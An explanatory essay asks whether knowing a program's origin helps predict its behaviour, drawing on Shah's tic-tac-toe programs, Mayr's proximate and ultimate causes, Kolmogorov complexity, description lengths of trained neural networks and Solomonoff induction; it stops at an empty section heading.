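# Does Knowing Where a Program Came From Help Predict What It Does?

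## What is the difference between explaining why a program exists and explaining what it does?

A program, in the broad sense, is a set of instructions that turns inputs into outputs. Chess software is a program, and biologists often describe the inherited instructions that send a bird south in autumn as one too. One way to explain a program is to describe its origin, including the designer, natural selection or training run that produced it and the materials that went in. The other is to describe its mechanism, the steps by which it gets from input to output. How much each explanation helps with prediction is a separate question, which biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied using rather different terms.

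### Two players, one set of moves

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), an essay on what it means for an AI system to have a goal, Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe programs. One uses minimax, a standard procedure for two-player games that works backwards from finished games. A finished position scores +1 if the program has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 for a draw. An unfinished position gets the highest score among the positions that can follow it if the program moves next, and the lowest if the opponent does, on the assumption that the opponent will pick whatever is worst for the program. The program then plays a move that leads to a position with the best score.

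The other program instead looks up the current position in a table that lists one move for each position, and plays that move. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, so the table would fit in a slim book.

Shah stipulates that the two programs play in exactly the same way. No series of ordinary games, however long, would show an observer which is which. Then he reverses the winning rule, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax program, which takes the rules as well as the position as input, still plays optimally. The table stays as it was, and Shah expects it to lose to "any opponent with half a brain". (Optimal play does not guarantee a win, since two perfect players draw the reversed game just as they draw the ordinary one.)

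Suppose X holds the left and middle squares of the top row, O holds the left and middle squares of the row below, and X is to move. Under the ordinary rule, the top right corner wins immediately, and both the table player and the minimax program take it. Under the reversed rule, that corner loses immediately, but the table player still takes it. The minimax program scores the corner at −1. It also scores the right-hand square of the middle row at −1, because O can then force X to take the top right corner on X's last move. Any square in the bottom row secures a draw, so the minimax program plays one of those.

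"Its maker built it to win" explains well why each program exists, and it supports a decent prediction about how each will play ordinary games. But because it is true of both programs, it doesn't distinguish them, and it gives no basis for predicting what either will do in the reversed game.

The difference between the table and Shah's minimax program depends on where the winning rule is kept, not just on search. The table's maker used the rule once, to fill in the entries, and the finished table no longer contains it. The minimax program takes the rule as an input and applies it afresh at every move. If a programmer had written the old winning condition into the minimax code instead, the search would still steer towards three in a row and lose as badly as the table. One reader of the essay objected that goal-directed work may have gone into making the table, or even into specifying which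 table to make. A reply in the same discussion was that somebody's goal did pick this table out of all the possible ones, but the goal need not be inside the system. That reply seems right, and it illustrates the distinction between origin and mechanism.

### How and why in biology

Biologists had been arguing about this for decades. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr divided his science in two. Functional biologists ask how an organ or a molecule operates, while evolutionary biologists ask why. Mayr thought "why?" was ambiguous, since it can mean "how come?" or "what for?", and he took evolutionists to mean the historical "how come?". That question asks for an origin, whereas "what for?" asks for a purpose, which can be either what a maker wanted or the result for which selection favoured a thing. Mayr himself held that a migrating bird acts purposefully,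 in the way a programmed computer does, but that the natural selection that produced the bird has no purpose.

Mayr's example was a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. He listed four legitimate causes. The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and it has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to certain signals, which the screech owl nesting next to it lacks. Mayr called these the ultimate causes of the migration. The other two were that the days had shortened past a certain length and that a cold air mass came through on the 25th. He called these, together with the bird's physiological state, the proximate causes. He thought many heated disputes about "the" cause of something in biology came from one party talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones.

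Mayr's four causes are equally good as explanations of the warbler's departure, but some are more useful than others for predicting it. The food shortage suggests that the warbler will be gone before winter, and inherited constitution suggests that the warbler will leave and the owl will stay. Day length narrows the departure to part of the season, and only the weather indicates which night. Mayr did not rank the causes this way, but he did hold that explanation and prediction are independent of each other, and he thought natural selection was far better at explaining than at predicting.

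He also quoted a case from the physiologist Jacques Loeb that resembles the reversed game of tic-tac-toe. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. But even the youngest tadpoles, which could not survive on land, grow legs when fed thyroid gland. The adaptation explanation may still be true, but someone who relied on it would have expected no legs unless they also knew about the thyroid's effect.

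Richard Dawkins makes the same distinction in the first chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), where he separates the question of how a complex thing works from the question of how it came to exist. Niko Tinbergen had earlier proposed four questions. In *On aims and methods of Ethology* (1963), he argued that biologists should ask what causes a behaviour in the animal, how it develops in the individual, what its survival value is and how it evolved. He took the other three from Julian Huxley and added development. Textbooks now tend to group the four under Mayr's two headings. Boise State University's *Tinbergen's Four Questions*, for instance, puts survival value and evolution under ultimate causation and whatever concerns the individual organism under proximate causation. Tinbergen described his classification as pragmatic rather than logical, and Taborsky (2014) attributes part of its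 long influence to a misunderstanding of his aims.

Textbooks group development with physiology because both happen within one lifetime. This is slightly awkward for someone interested in prediction, because development is also part of how a particular animal came to be the way it is. It is cleaner to count both evolution and development as "origin". Purpose then corresponds to survival value, and mechanism to what Tinbergen called causation.

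Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, argue that Mayr's proximate and ultimate causes act on each other far more often than he allowed. Migration fits his scheme because migrating birds do not alter the seasons. The peacock's tail fits less well. It evolved because peahens prefer it, so their preference is an ultimate cause of the tail. But the preference is also a proximate fact about peahens, modified by their experience while growing up, and it evolved in turn because tails varied. Similarly, selection by the soil explains why earthworms process soil as they do, but ancestral worms made much of that soil. Laland and colleagues agree with Mayr that how-answers and why-answers do not compete, but they reject his view that an evolutionary explanation may never appeal to development or learning. They would make two-way causation the default assumption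 and one-way causation the special case. They add that Tinbergen's four questions do not solve the problem, because the answers to those also depend on one another.

Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations still has defenders. Some of those whom Laland and colleagues criticise hold that cultural transmission, for example, is a proximate mechanism, and that an ultimate explanation must still show why the behaviour raises fitness. Bock (2017), in *Dual Causality and the Autonomy of Biology*, maintains that the distinction remains an essential foundation and that a full biological explanation requires both kinds. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the critics never denied that biology needs both.

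A better reply, at least for prediction, uses Laland and colleagues' own causal diagrams. If origin causes mechanism, mechanism causes behaviour, and origin has no other route to behaviour, then anyone who already knows the mechanism learns nothing more about the behaviour from being told the origin. The history of a peahen's preference, however complicated, affects her choice today only through the current state of her brain. The feedback runs through later generations, so the two kinds of cause can interact over evolutionary time and still be distinct at any given moment.

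That argument depends heavily on two conditions. The first, "no other route", fails for the earthworm, whose ancestry affects its behaviour through the soil as well as through its body. A biologist with a complete wiring diagram of the worm could still learn from its history what sort of soil it is likely to meet. The second, "already knows Y", requires knowing the whole mechanism and having the time to work through it. A bounded predictor, one with limited time and memory, seldom meets either requirement. When knowledge of the mechanism is partial, or would take too much time or memory to use, knowledge of the origin may be informative again.

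### What one can know, and what one can predict

Even in tic-tac-toe, knowing a program's origin, purpose or mechanism gives you different information. Suppose the table's maker filled it in by running the minimax program on every position and copying down the answers. Someone who knows this and has a copy of the minimax program can reproduce every entry without seeing the table. Someone who knows only that the table's purpose is to play without losing can't even predict its first move, because all nine opening moves hold a draw against perfect play. Someone who knows the mechanism knows that the moves come from a table and what its entries are.

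It also matters whether one is predicting the program's exact output (the square it will take next), the final outcome (a win, draw or loss), or its behaviour in new conditions, such as a bigger board or the reversed rule. Success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another. Mayr describes an outcome that experimenters could predict without following the steps. When two species of flour beetle share a container of sifted flour, one always displaces the other. At 70 per cent humidity, *Tribolium castaneum* won all 30 trials at 34°C and 55 of 66 at 29°C. An experimenter at the lower temperature could be certain that one species would survive and fairly confident which, without knowing what any particular beetle would do.

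Knowing a program's purpose is most useful for predicting outcomes. If the maker was competent, the program will not lose at ordinary tic-tac-toe, and we can predict this without knowing any of its moves. Purpose is a less reliable guide in new conditions, which are central to Shah's account of goals. On his account, to call something a goal of a system is to claim that one can predict the system's behaviour in novel circumstances by working out what would best achieve the goal. By that standard, the lookup table serves its maker's purpose but has no goal of its own. Philosophers make a related distinction between the design stance, which assumes that a thing works as its maker intended, and the intentional stance, which treats it as a rational agent. Shah cautions that people may ascribe a goal because the resulting predictions are accurate, or merely because they know too little about the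 system to have a better model, and that the ascription deserves much less confidence in the second case.

Knowing how a program was made can predict its behavior in new conditions better than knowing what it was made for. Shah mentions OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Knowing this, one can guess that the system never encountered certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and would probably handle them badly. One couldn't guess this just from knowing that OpenAI wanted the system to win. Shah offers the example as an illustration and reports no test of it, but the reasoning is sound enough.

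Two of Mayr's examples suggest that flexible mechanisms do not always cope with novelty better than rigid ones. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, such as a song sparrow, but seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, although it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow. Both inherited programs serve to get the bird in among its own kind. The cowbird's program specifies what to look for, rather like a table entry, while the gosling's specifies only how to find out. If another species raises both birds, the gosling is the one that follows the wrong animal. Someone who knew that cowbirds normally grow up in foster nests might have predicted this result, but knowing only the purpose the two programs share would not have been enough.

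### Measuring how much there is to know

To say that an origin contributes a lot to prediction, or a little, one needs some measure of how much there was to know in the first place. The usual candidate is description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in a fixed programming language:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

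Here U is the interpreter for the language and |p| is the number of bits in the program p. Since a string can encode anything on a computer, x may be a program or a table of a program's behaviour. *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) adds the technical requirement that no valid program be the beginning of another, which changes the values by at most a logarithmic amount.

The Python program `print("01"*500000)` outputs the string 010101… to a million digits. The program is 18 characters long, or 144 bits at eight bits each, so K(x) for this string is at most 144 when Python is the fixed language. If x is instead a list of a million coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list will output it. This is because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in a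 million of the 2ⁿ strings of length n can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input:

K(x|y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }

Let y be the million coin tosses and let x be the same list with every digit flipped. x is as incompressible as y, so K(x) is about a million bits. But given y, a one-line program that flips each digit produces x, so K(x|y) is a few hundred bits at most. If x is instead the program under study and y is an account of its origin, K(x|y) measures how much more information is needed to specify the program once its origin is known.

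Both definitions fix a language, but changing the language changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every string. Suppose someone writes, in language A, an interpreter for language B, and the interpreter takes c bits. Putting the interpreter in front of any program in B turns it into a program in A. So K measured in A exceeds K measured in B by at most c bits, whether x has ten digits or ten billion. An interpreter written in B for A gives a bound in the other direction. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, builds a machine for which the constant is easy to see. When its input begins with d zeros, it runs the rest on an existing standard machine, so no string's complexity rises by more than d bits.

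But the constant can be large. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that a program to print Feigenbaum's constants, two numbers from chaos theory, is non-trivial in Common Lisp but very short in a version of Lisp with a built-in command for printing them. Likewise, a language with a built-in perfect tic-tac-toe player would reduce Shah's minimax program to a single word. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for small programs, so a claim that one small program is simpler than another means little unless we specify the language. The choice of language also decides the answer to some finer questions. With some languages, a fast procedure that can look up which strings are incompressible can solve the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program ever stops. Milovanov proves that with a suitably chosen language, no fast procedure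 with the same ability can solve it.

The other difficulty is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could. Then a second program could go through all strings in order of length, compute K for each, and print the first string whose K exceeds one billion. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of a billion bits or fewer. The second program consists of the routine for K, a few extra lines and the number one billion. If it is a million bits long, it prints a string that no program of a billion bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the routine for K were longer than a billion bits, a higher threshold would restore the argument, since writing down a much larger number takes only a few more digits.

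Trying all the short programs does not get around this, because some of them run forever and no general test identifies which ones. One can run them all in parallel and record the shortest that has output x so far. The length of that program will eventually fall to K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has.

People can compute upper bounds on K. Any compression program gives one, and Aaronson notes that comparing the sizes of files compressed with gzip has proved useful for measuring the similarity of DNA sequences. A sceptical reader asked whether the complexity of Feigenbaum's constants dropped when mathematicians found a short way of calculating them. Aaronson explains that it did not, because the short program had existed all along and only the best known upper bound came down. Similarly, finding out where a program came from cannot lower its K, though it may show that K was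 lower than anyone had thought.

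## Does knowing how a program was made shorten its description?

An account of a program's origin is also a description of the program, if it is complete enough for someone to follow it and end up with the same program. Suppose that a generator G, given a seed s, outputs the program p. Anyone who wants to send p to a friend can send G and s instead, along with a fixed instruction to run the one on the other. So

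K(p) ≤ K(G) + K(s) + c

where c is the length of the instruction, which is the same for every generator and every seed. (The lengths simply add up because no valid program is the beginning of another, so the friend can tell where G stops and s starts.) Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the same inequality for any deterministic procedure applied to any string.

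The tic-tac-toe table's 5,478 entries, for example, take about 22,000 bits at four bits per move. But a program that runs minimax on every position and prints the answers fits comfortably into 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, so the table's K is at most about that. No seed is needed if the program breaks ties by always taking the first tied move in reading order. But if the table's maker rolled dice to break each tie, the rolls are the seed, and a description of that particular table has to include them.

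The same reasoning limits how much an origin can save. One way to describe p is to state some fact y about its origin and then describe p to someone who knows y. This gives K(p) ≤ K(y) + K(p|y) + c, or, rearranged,

K(p) − K(p|y) ≤ K(y) + c

Knowing y cannot shorten the description of p by more than the length of y itself, give or take a constant.

### Three sizes for one chess player

Michele Campolo had argued that goal-directed behaviour has a short description. In an online exchange with Campolo, Steven Byrnes raised a harder case, an imagined chess player like AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned by playing against itself. In his example, the reward rule that checks for checkmate takes 100 bytes. The training code takes 50,000 bytes, and the neural network it produces has a billion parameters and takes a billion bytes to write out. Byrnes asked which of the three numbers was the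 complexity of the trained player.

The billion bytes is the size of what runs while the player is choosing a move, which Byrnes explained was the sort of complexity he had in mind. K is at most about 400,000 bits, compared with 8 billion for the written-out network, because anyone who receives the training code can run it and obtain the network. Byrnes guessed that Campolo would choose the 50,000 bytes for this reason, and he was right that K does not depend on the year of computing needed to run the code. Still, 50,000 bytes is only an upper bound, since a shorter training program might produce the same network. The 100 bytes is not an upper bound, because a rule for recognising checkmate does not output a network. Knowing that rule can shorten the network's description by at most slightly more than 800 bits, the length of the rule.

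The limit on savings also applies to the training code, so knowing it lowers the network's complexity by at most about 400,000 bits. Someone who had only the written-out network and then found the training code would go from a description of 8 billion bits to one of 400,000. This is consistent with the limit because the discovery lowers only the best known upper bound on the network's complexity, as with Feigenbaum's constants. In practice, knowing a program's origin is most useful in cases like this, because nobody would guess from a billion parameters that so short a description existed.

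Byrnes's figure of 50,000 bytes holds only if the training games come from self-play, the 50,000 bytes include the rules of chess and the point at which training stops, and the randomness is recorded. Training normally starts from random parameters and uses random numbers to vary the games. If a pseudorandom generator supplies these from a 64-bit seed, the seed adds 64 bits. If they come from electrical noise, the description has to include the noise. A billion starting parameters with eight random bits each would take 8 billion bits, and the description of the origin would then be no shorter than the network. Small variations in the order in which parallel processors add numbers can also change the result, so a description of the exact network would need to fix that order too.

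The exact network often doesn't matter, because another run with different noise would produce a player just as good. In that case, a description of something like p is enough, and it can be far shorter than a description of p itself. Its length, however, doesn't answer the original question of how long a description of p is.

### The cost of pointing

Some true accounts of a program's origin do not shorten its description. A program of a few lines can list every string of 1,000 bits, including every program of that length. Knowing that a program p came from this generator does not help, because one still has to specify which item on the list p is, and a number that picks out one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ items takes about 1,000 bits. By the same counting argument that applies to coin tosses, almost none of the items has a noticeably shorter description.

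In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) supposes that a program containing only the laws of physics, perhaps 500 bits long, could generate the entire universe, including every quantum branch. The K of the universe would then be 500 bits, but the K of the Earth alone would be far higher, because a description of the Earth would also need directions for finding it in the universe. He thinks that with so many branches, the directions would be about as long as a list of the positions of all the Earth's atoms. The 500 bits are an illustration, not a measurement, but the same reasoning applies to any generator with a very large output. Knowing that a program came out of the laws of physics doesn't help to distinguish it from other programs, because this is true of every program ever written.

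### What selection supplies

Most real programs have been tested by somebody or something. Suppose a maker tosses a coin 1,000 times to get a candidate program, tests it, and starts again if it fails. One candidate in a million passes, and p is the first that does. A million is about 2²⁰, so about 2⁹⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible candidates would pass. Someone who knows the test can number these in order and specify p by its number, which takes about 980 bits. p is very unlikely to have a much shorter description, because the coin made all the passing candidates equally likely, and fewer than one in a million of them have a description below 960 bits.

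So knowing that p passed shortens its description by about 20 bits, to about 980. In general, a test that passes a fraction f of candidates provides log₂(1/f) bits, so a test a thousand times stricter provides only about ten more. This assumes that the reader already knows the test. If not, the description has to include it, and if stating the test takes more than 20 bits, the description will be longer than one that doesn't use the test.

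Repeated selection can supply much more. Suppose there are fifty tests, each passing one in a million of the candidates that survived the previous tests. Only about eleven of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates pass all fifty, so specifying one of them takes less than four bits. Nobody could find one by tossing coins, since it would take about 10³⁰⁰ attempts. A breeder who varies the survivors of each round might find one, if the tests build on one another.

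How much 20 bits help with prediction depends on the test. If the test checks that a program correctly sorts every list of three small numbers, anyone who knows p passed can predict its output on those lists, and may not care about anything else. The other 980 bits determine what p does with longer lists, as well as details of how p is written that never affect its output. Counting bits doesn't distinguish details that affect behaviour from those that don't.

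Suppose another maker uses the same test but tries the candidates in numerical order, starting from 1,000 zeros, and keeps the first that passes. If the test always finishes, a few lines of code can repeat this search, so someone who knows the test and the order needs no further information to find p.

This origin looks much more informative, but p is also a much simpler program. If the passing candidates are scattered evenly, the search ends after roughly a million attempts, so p is a number of about 20 bits with about 980 zeros in front of it. A few dozen bits would be enough to describe p to someone who had never heard of the test. The maker could disguise this by trying the candidates in a scrambled order, but the scrambling rule and a position of about 20 bits would still specify p.

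Both makers could truthfully say that they tried candidates until one passed, but the first maker's account leaves 980 bits unspecified and the second's leaves none. How much a selected program's history reveals depends on where the candidates came from, which a description of the test leaves out. Candidates from a pseudorandom generator belong with the second maker's, provided that somebody kept the seed.

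### A winner no more complex than its tournament

Yudkowsky describes a selection process of this fully determined kind. A computer program defines an artificial biology, evolves 10⁴⁴ organisms (one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth), makes them compete, and prints the organism with the highest score after a set number of generations. The winner's K is at most the length of this program plus the usual constant, even though the organisms seem to become more intricate over the generations.

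The word "highest" is a very short way of pointing to one organism. But in this closed world, even an arbitrary loser would take few extra bits to specify. Numbering 10⁴⁴ organisms takes only 147 bits, so the K of any organism in the tournament is at most about 147 bits above that of the tournament itself, plus the few bits needed to state the number's length.

Yudkowsky adds that if someone made a few million random changes to the biology, the K of the system would rise sharply, because an exact description would have to list the changes. Changes made according to a compact criterion would add only the criterion's length. Biological evolution resembles the tournament with random changes, at least if mutations are as unpredictable as they seem. Describing a warbler through its history would require including the mutations its ancestors kept, because natural selection explains why they kept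 those mutations but not why the mutations occurred.

One commenter on the essay objected that K doesn't capture what people ordinarily mean by complexity. Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof with a very small K, because a short program can go through all possible proofs in order and print the first one that works. By this measure, that proof may be simpler than a standard proof of a basic calculus theorem. No mathematician would agree, and the commenter suggested that learning about the short program wouldn't change their minds.

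I think this is right about the ordinary meaning, and Yudkowsky agrees when he distinguishes K from the number of gears in a machine. The commenter also objected to using K in Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer simpler hypotheses, and on that point they do disagree. The objection matters for prediction because K measures how much information one would have to supply to a computer with unlimited resources, while a mathematician reading the proof has limited ones. Finzi and colleagues make a similar objection using AlphaZero. Its rules and learning algorithm are both short, so measured by K it learned almost nothing from its training, which they consider plainly wrong. They propose a measure called epiplexity, which counts the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data.

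### Programs that learn from outside data

AlphaZero generated its own games, but most neural networks learn from material that their training code does not contain. If d is that material, the bound becomes

K(p) ≤ K(G) + K(s) + K(d) + c

and d is usually by far the largest term. Leaving it out would be like describing a scholar by her school timetable and omitting the books.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) measured part of this term for networks that classify images. Alice and Bob both have the images, and Alice wants to send Bob the correct labels in as few bits as possible. The images come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. Sending the parameters of a trained network would take far more bits than sending the labels themselves.

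She needs fewer bits with prequential coding, in which she sends the labels in blocks and never sends the network. Alice sends the first few labels as they are. She and Bob then each train the same network on those labels, with the same code and random seed. Alice uses the network's predictions to encode the next block, and Bob uses them to decode it. A label to which the network gave probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits, so a label predicted with 50% confidence takes one bit, and one predicted with 99% confidence takes about a seventieth of a bit. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each new block. At the end, Bob has all the labels and can train the same final network as Alice.

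| What Alice sends | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| The labels as they are | 199,000 bits | 166,000 bits |
| A network's parameters as 32-bit numbers | over 8.6 million bits | over 428 million bits |
| Parameters after specialised network compression | over 400,000 bits | over 14 million bits |
| The labels in prequential code | 4,100 bits | 45,300 bits |

The best prequential networks classified 99.5% of new MNIST images and 93.3% of new CIFAR10 images correctly. For someone who already has the images, the code and the seed, a network of this quality therefore has a complexity of at most about 45,300 bits, whereas its parameters might take hundreds of millions. Most of that saving comes from knowing the network's origin, because the plain labels take only 166,000 bits and anyone who also has them can rerun the training. Prequential coding then shortens the labels by a factor of nearly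 four.

But Bob already had the CIFAR10 training images, which take about 1.2 billion bits in raw form, more than the 428 million bits of parameters. No known method would compress them to anything like 45,300 bits. For someone who has neither the images nor the network, receiving the network itself could well take fewer bits than receiving everything needed to retrain it. The figures in the table are conditional complexities, so how impressive they are depends on what the recipient already has.

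The data term can be unavoidable, as it is when the labels are random. A network can learn to reproduce random labels perfectly, but Blier and Ollivier show, by the same counting argument as for coin tosses, that no code can shorten them much. Since the labels can be read off a network that has memorised them, a network that has memorised random labels for all of CIFAR10 almost certainly has a complexity of at least about 166,000 bits, even given the images and the training code.

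In 2018 it was still unclear whether the length of a prequential code measures anything about the network, because every bit of the code encodes a label. Blier and Ollivier suggested subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the labels for a receiver who already has the final network, and treating the difference as the information in the parameters. Yang, Shi and colleagues prove a version of this in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026). They show that, on average, the difference is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters for someone who knows the inputs and how often training produces each possible set of parameters. This description length measures what remains to be specified once the origin is known, which is different from K itself.

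The proof requires, roughly, that the trained network give its training labels at least as much probability as one could assign to them from knowing which parameters training produced. This condition fails for networks that fit the data badly and for those that memorise it too thoroughly, and nobody can check it directly for a realistic network. Yang and colleagues instead tested a consequence. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR10, the difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. This result is encouraging for the measure but does not establish that the condition held.

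Prequential coding has a weakness when applied to language models. Text has no separate inputs that the receiver already has, so the code must reproduce the exact training text, including the unpredictable details that the model never learns. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one, or in some of their experiments a character or a pixel). The prequential codes were longer than the parameters written as 32-bit numbers.

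Their alternative exploits the fact that the exact text matters little. A student model generates candidate passages from a shared random seed, and a teacher model, which has trained on real data, picks one for the student to learn from. The code records only the teacher's picks. When teacher and student nearly agree, almost any candidate is suitable, so recording the pick takes very few bits. For language models trained with the most efficient balance of size and data, the total code length was about one bit per parameter.

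This is a large saving, but the code describes the student, a different program that behaves much like the teacher. The code also keeps growing throughout training, even if the student later forgets what it learned early on. Qiu and colleagues regard this as an open problem. It applies to any attempt to describe a program by its origins, since a complete history includes influences that left no trace in the program.

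### Does a designer merely move the complexity?

If training data must be counted, so must whatever a human designer brings to the job. The generator of Shah's minimax program is then literally its programmer. The bound holds for her as for any other generator, but it is useless, because a description of her complete enough to determine what she would type would be vastly longer than the program. For the same reason, the shortest description of most things people make leaves out the people who made them.

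Yet people do predict what programs will do from what they know about the people who made them. They can because they already know a great deal about people, so the relevant quantity is K(p|y), where y is everything they already know. They don't have to learn y again for each new program. Someone who knew nothing about human beings and wanted to understand a single tic-tac-toe program would do better to read the code than to learn about programmers first.

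The bound allows a maker to be less capable than its product, because something with a higher K can be either more or less capable than something with a lower K. Yudkowsky dismisses the opposite view as the sophistry that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". A 400-bit program might unfold into a civilisation far more powerful than the person who wrote it, but that person would still have the higher K, since specifying one particular human brain takes many more than 400 bits.

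The most famous argument about designers and complexity concerns God. Dawkins argues in *The Blind Watchmaker*, and at more length in *The God Delusion* (2006), that a designer cannot explain the organised complexity of living things, because a being able to design them would have to be at least as complex and would also need explaining. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds in *The Existence of God* (1979) and later books that God is simple. Theism postulates a single person with unlimited power, knowledge and freedom, and Swinburne thinks "no limit" is a simpler hypothesis than any particular finite limit. Dawkins replies that a being who monitors and controls every particle in the universe could not be simple.

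Description length partly supports Dawkins. If a designer's nature settles every detail of a world, the designer's K must be at least the world's K, minus a constant. A simple designer then couldn't fully explain a world with a high K. But the same inequality applies to natural selection, which also needs either complex laws or a long record of accidents to produce a complex result. And we don't know that the world has a high K. If the universe had 500 bits of laws, as Yudkowsky pictures it, the inequality would allow a designer of about 500 bits too. Swinburne's God also acts freely. If that means God's nature leaves some choices open, those choices act as a seed. The designer can then be simpler than the world, but the full explanation has to include the choices.

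It is harder to say whether Swinburne's God is simple in this sense. "Unlimited power and perfect goodness" takes only a few words of English, but K measures the length of a program, which would have to spell out what counts as good, and presumably what counts as a person whose good matters. In one online debate, a participant claimed that the idea of an agent must have a low K, because a short program could simulate a simple universe until a superintelligence took it over, and the superintelligence could identify agents. The reply was that the program would still have to locate the superintelligence, put the question to it and decode the answer, and that nobody had shown that a short program could do this. I find the reply convincing, and it again concerns the added program length needed to point to something.

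There is also little prospect of proving that God is complex. Gregory Chaitin showed that any given system of axioms has a limit beyond which it cannot prove a lower bound on the K of any particular string, and Finzi and colleagues note that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. Swinburne's side could in principle show that God is simple by writing a short program that specifies God, but nobody has written one.

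The two men may mean different things by complexity. Dawkins means roughly that a thing's parts are arranged in a way that is very unlikely to have come about by chance. A string of a million zeros is as unlikely to result from coin tosses as any other string of that length, but its K is tiny, while a typical string of tosses has an enormous K and no organisation. Arguing that a designer is probable because it has a short description also requires the premise that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, which is not part of the definition of K.

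## Does a short description make a program's behaviour predictable?

A short description makes a program's behaviour predictable if the predictor has unlimited computing power, even if it isn't given the description. It can do this using Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

Suppose a program prints an endless stream of 0s and 1s, and a predictor has to guess each bit before seeing it. In Solomonoff's method, the predictor starts with every possible program and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. After each bit of the stream, the predictor discards every program that would have printed something else. The predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 is then the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print a 1 next.

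Suppose the true program is 400 bits long and the predictor always guesses the more probable bit. The programs' weights initially add up to at most 1. Whenever a guess is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that printed the wrong bit, and the predictor discards them all. After m wrong guesses, at most 2⁻ᵐ of the weight is left. The predictor never discards the true program, whose weight is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, so it makes at most 400 wrong guesses, even if the stream runs forever.

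Solomonoff's own bound also covers sources that involve chance, such as a biased coin. Let μₜ be the true probability that bit t is 1, given the bits before it, and let ξₜ be the predictor's probability. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states the bound as

Σₜ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] < ½ ln 2 · K(μ)

where E is the average over the streams that the source might produce, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. Since ½ ln 2 is about 0.347, a 400-bit source allows a total squared error of about 139 over the whole infinite stream. Someone who said "50%" every time about a stream with no randomness in it would use that up in about 555 bits.

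Hutter's derivation also includes the usual additive constant for the choice of programming language, which can be larger than a 400-bit source. If running the 400-bit program in the predictor's language requires a 1,000-bit interpreter, the limit rises from 139 to about 485.

Someone who has the program and can run it makes no mistakes on a stream without randomness. So for an unlimited predictor, learning the program saves at most 400 mistakes, however long the stream. This is much the same limit as the one on a fact about a program's origin, which cannot shorten the program's description by more than the fact's own length, but it is counted in mistakes instead of bits.

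The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) also limits how often large errors can occur. With a total of 139, there is at most a 10% chance that the predictor's probability is off by more than ten percentage points on more than about 139,000 occasions. Those errors can come at any time. For example, a program well under 400 bits long can print a trillion zeros and then switch to something else. After the trillionth zero, a predictor using Solomonoff's method will be almost certain that another zero comes next.

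### No computer can run the ideal predictor

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no program can do what Solomonoff's method does. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can run that predictor and, at each step, write down whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 50%, so it never learns the resulting sequence. Solomonoff's method learns every sequence that a program can produce, so no computer can run it.

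The sequence that defeats a predictor need not be complicated. If the predictor is 10,000 bits long, the sequence has a description only slightly longer than that. This is closely related to Shane Legg's theorem on how complex good predictors must be. Solomonoff's method would make little more than 10,000 mistakes on the sequence.

As with K, a program can print estimates of Solomonoff's probabilities that eventually settle on the right value, but there is no general way to tell how close the current estimate is. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who wants a forecast must decide when to stop and use the current estimate. If a program can make that decision, the procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and there is some sequence it fails to predict.

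Solomonoff accepted this and proposed his method as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approach. Sterkenburg objects that, with a suitable choice of programming language and time limit, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it. The advice to approximate Solomonoff's method therefore has very little practical use. The ideal still helps explain why prediction fails. If someone cannot predict a program that has a short description, they must lack computing power, data or both, because a predictor with unlimited computing power would succeed given enough data.

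A predictor with limited computing power may fail to find the short description, or may have it but lack the time to run it. Even if the predictor can run it, the answer may arrive too late to be useful. The predictor would then need a shortcut, and there may not be one.

### A short description that nobody can find

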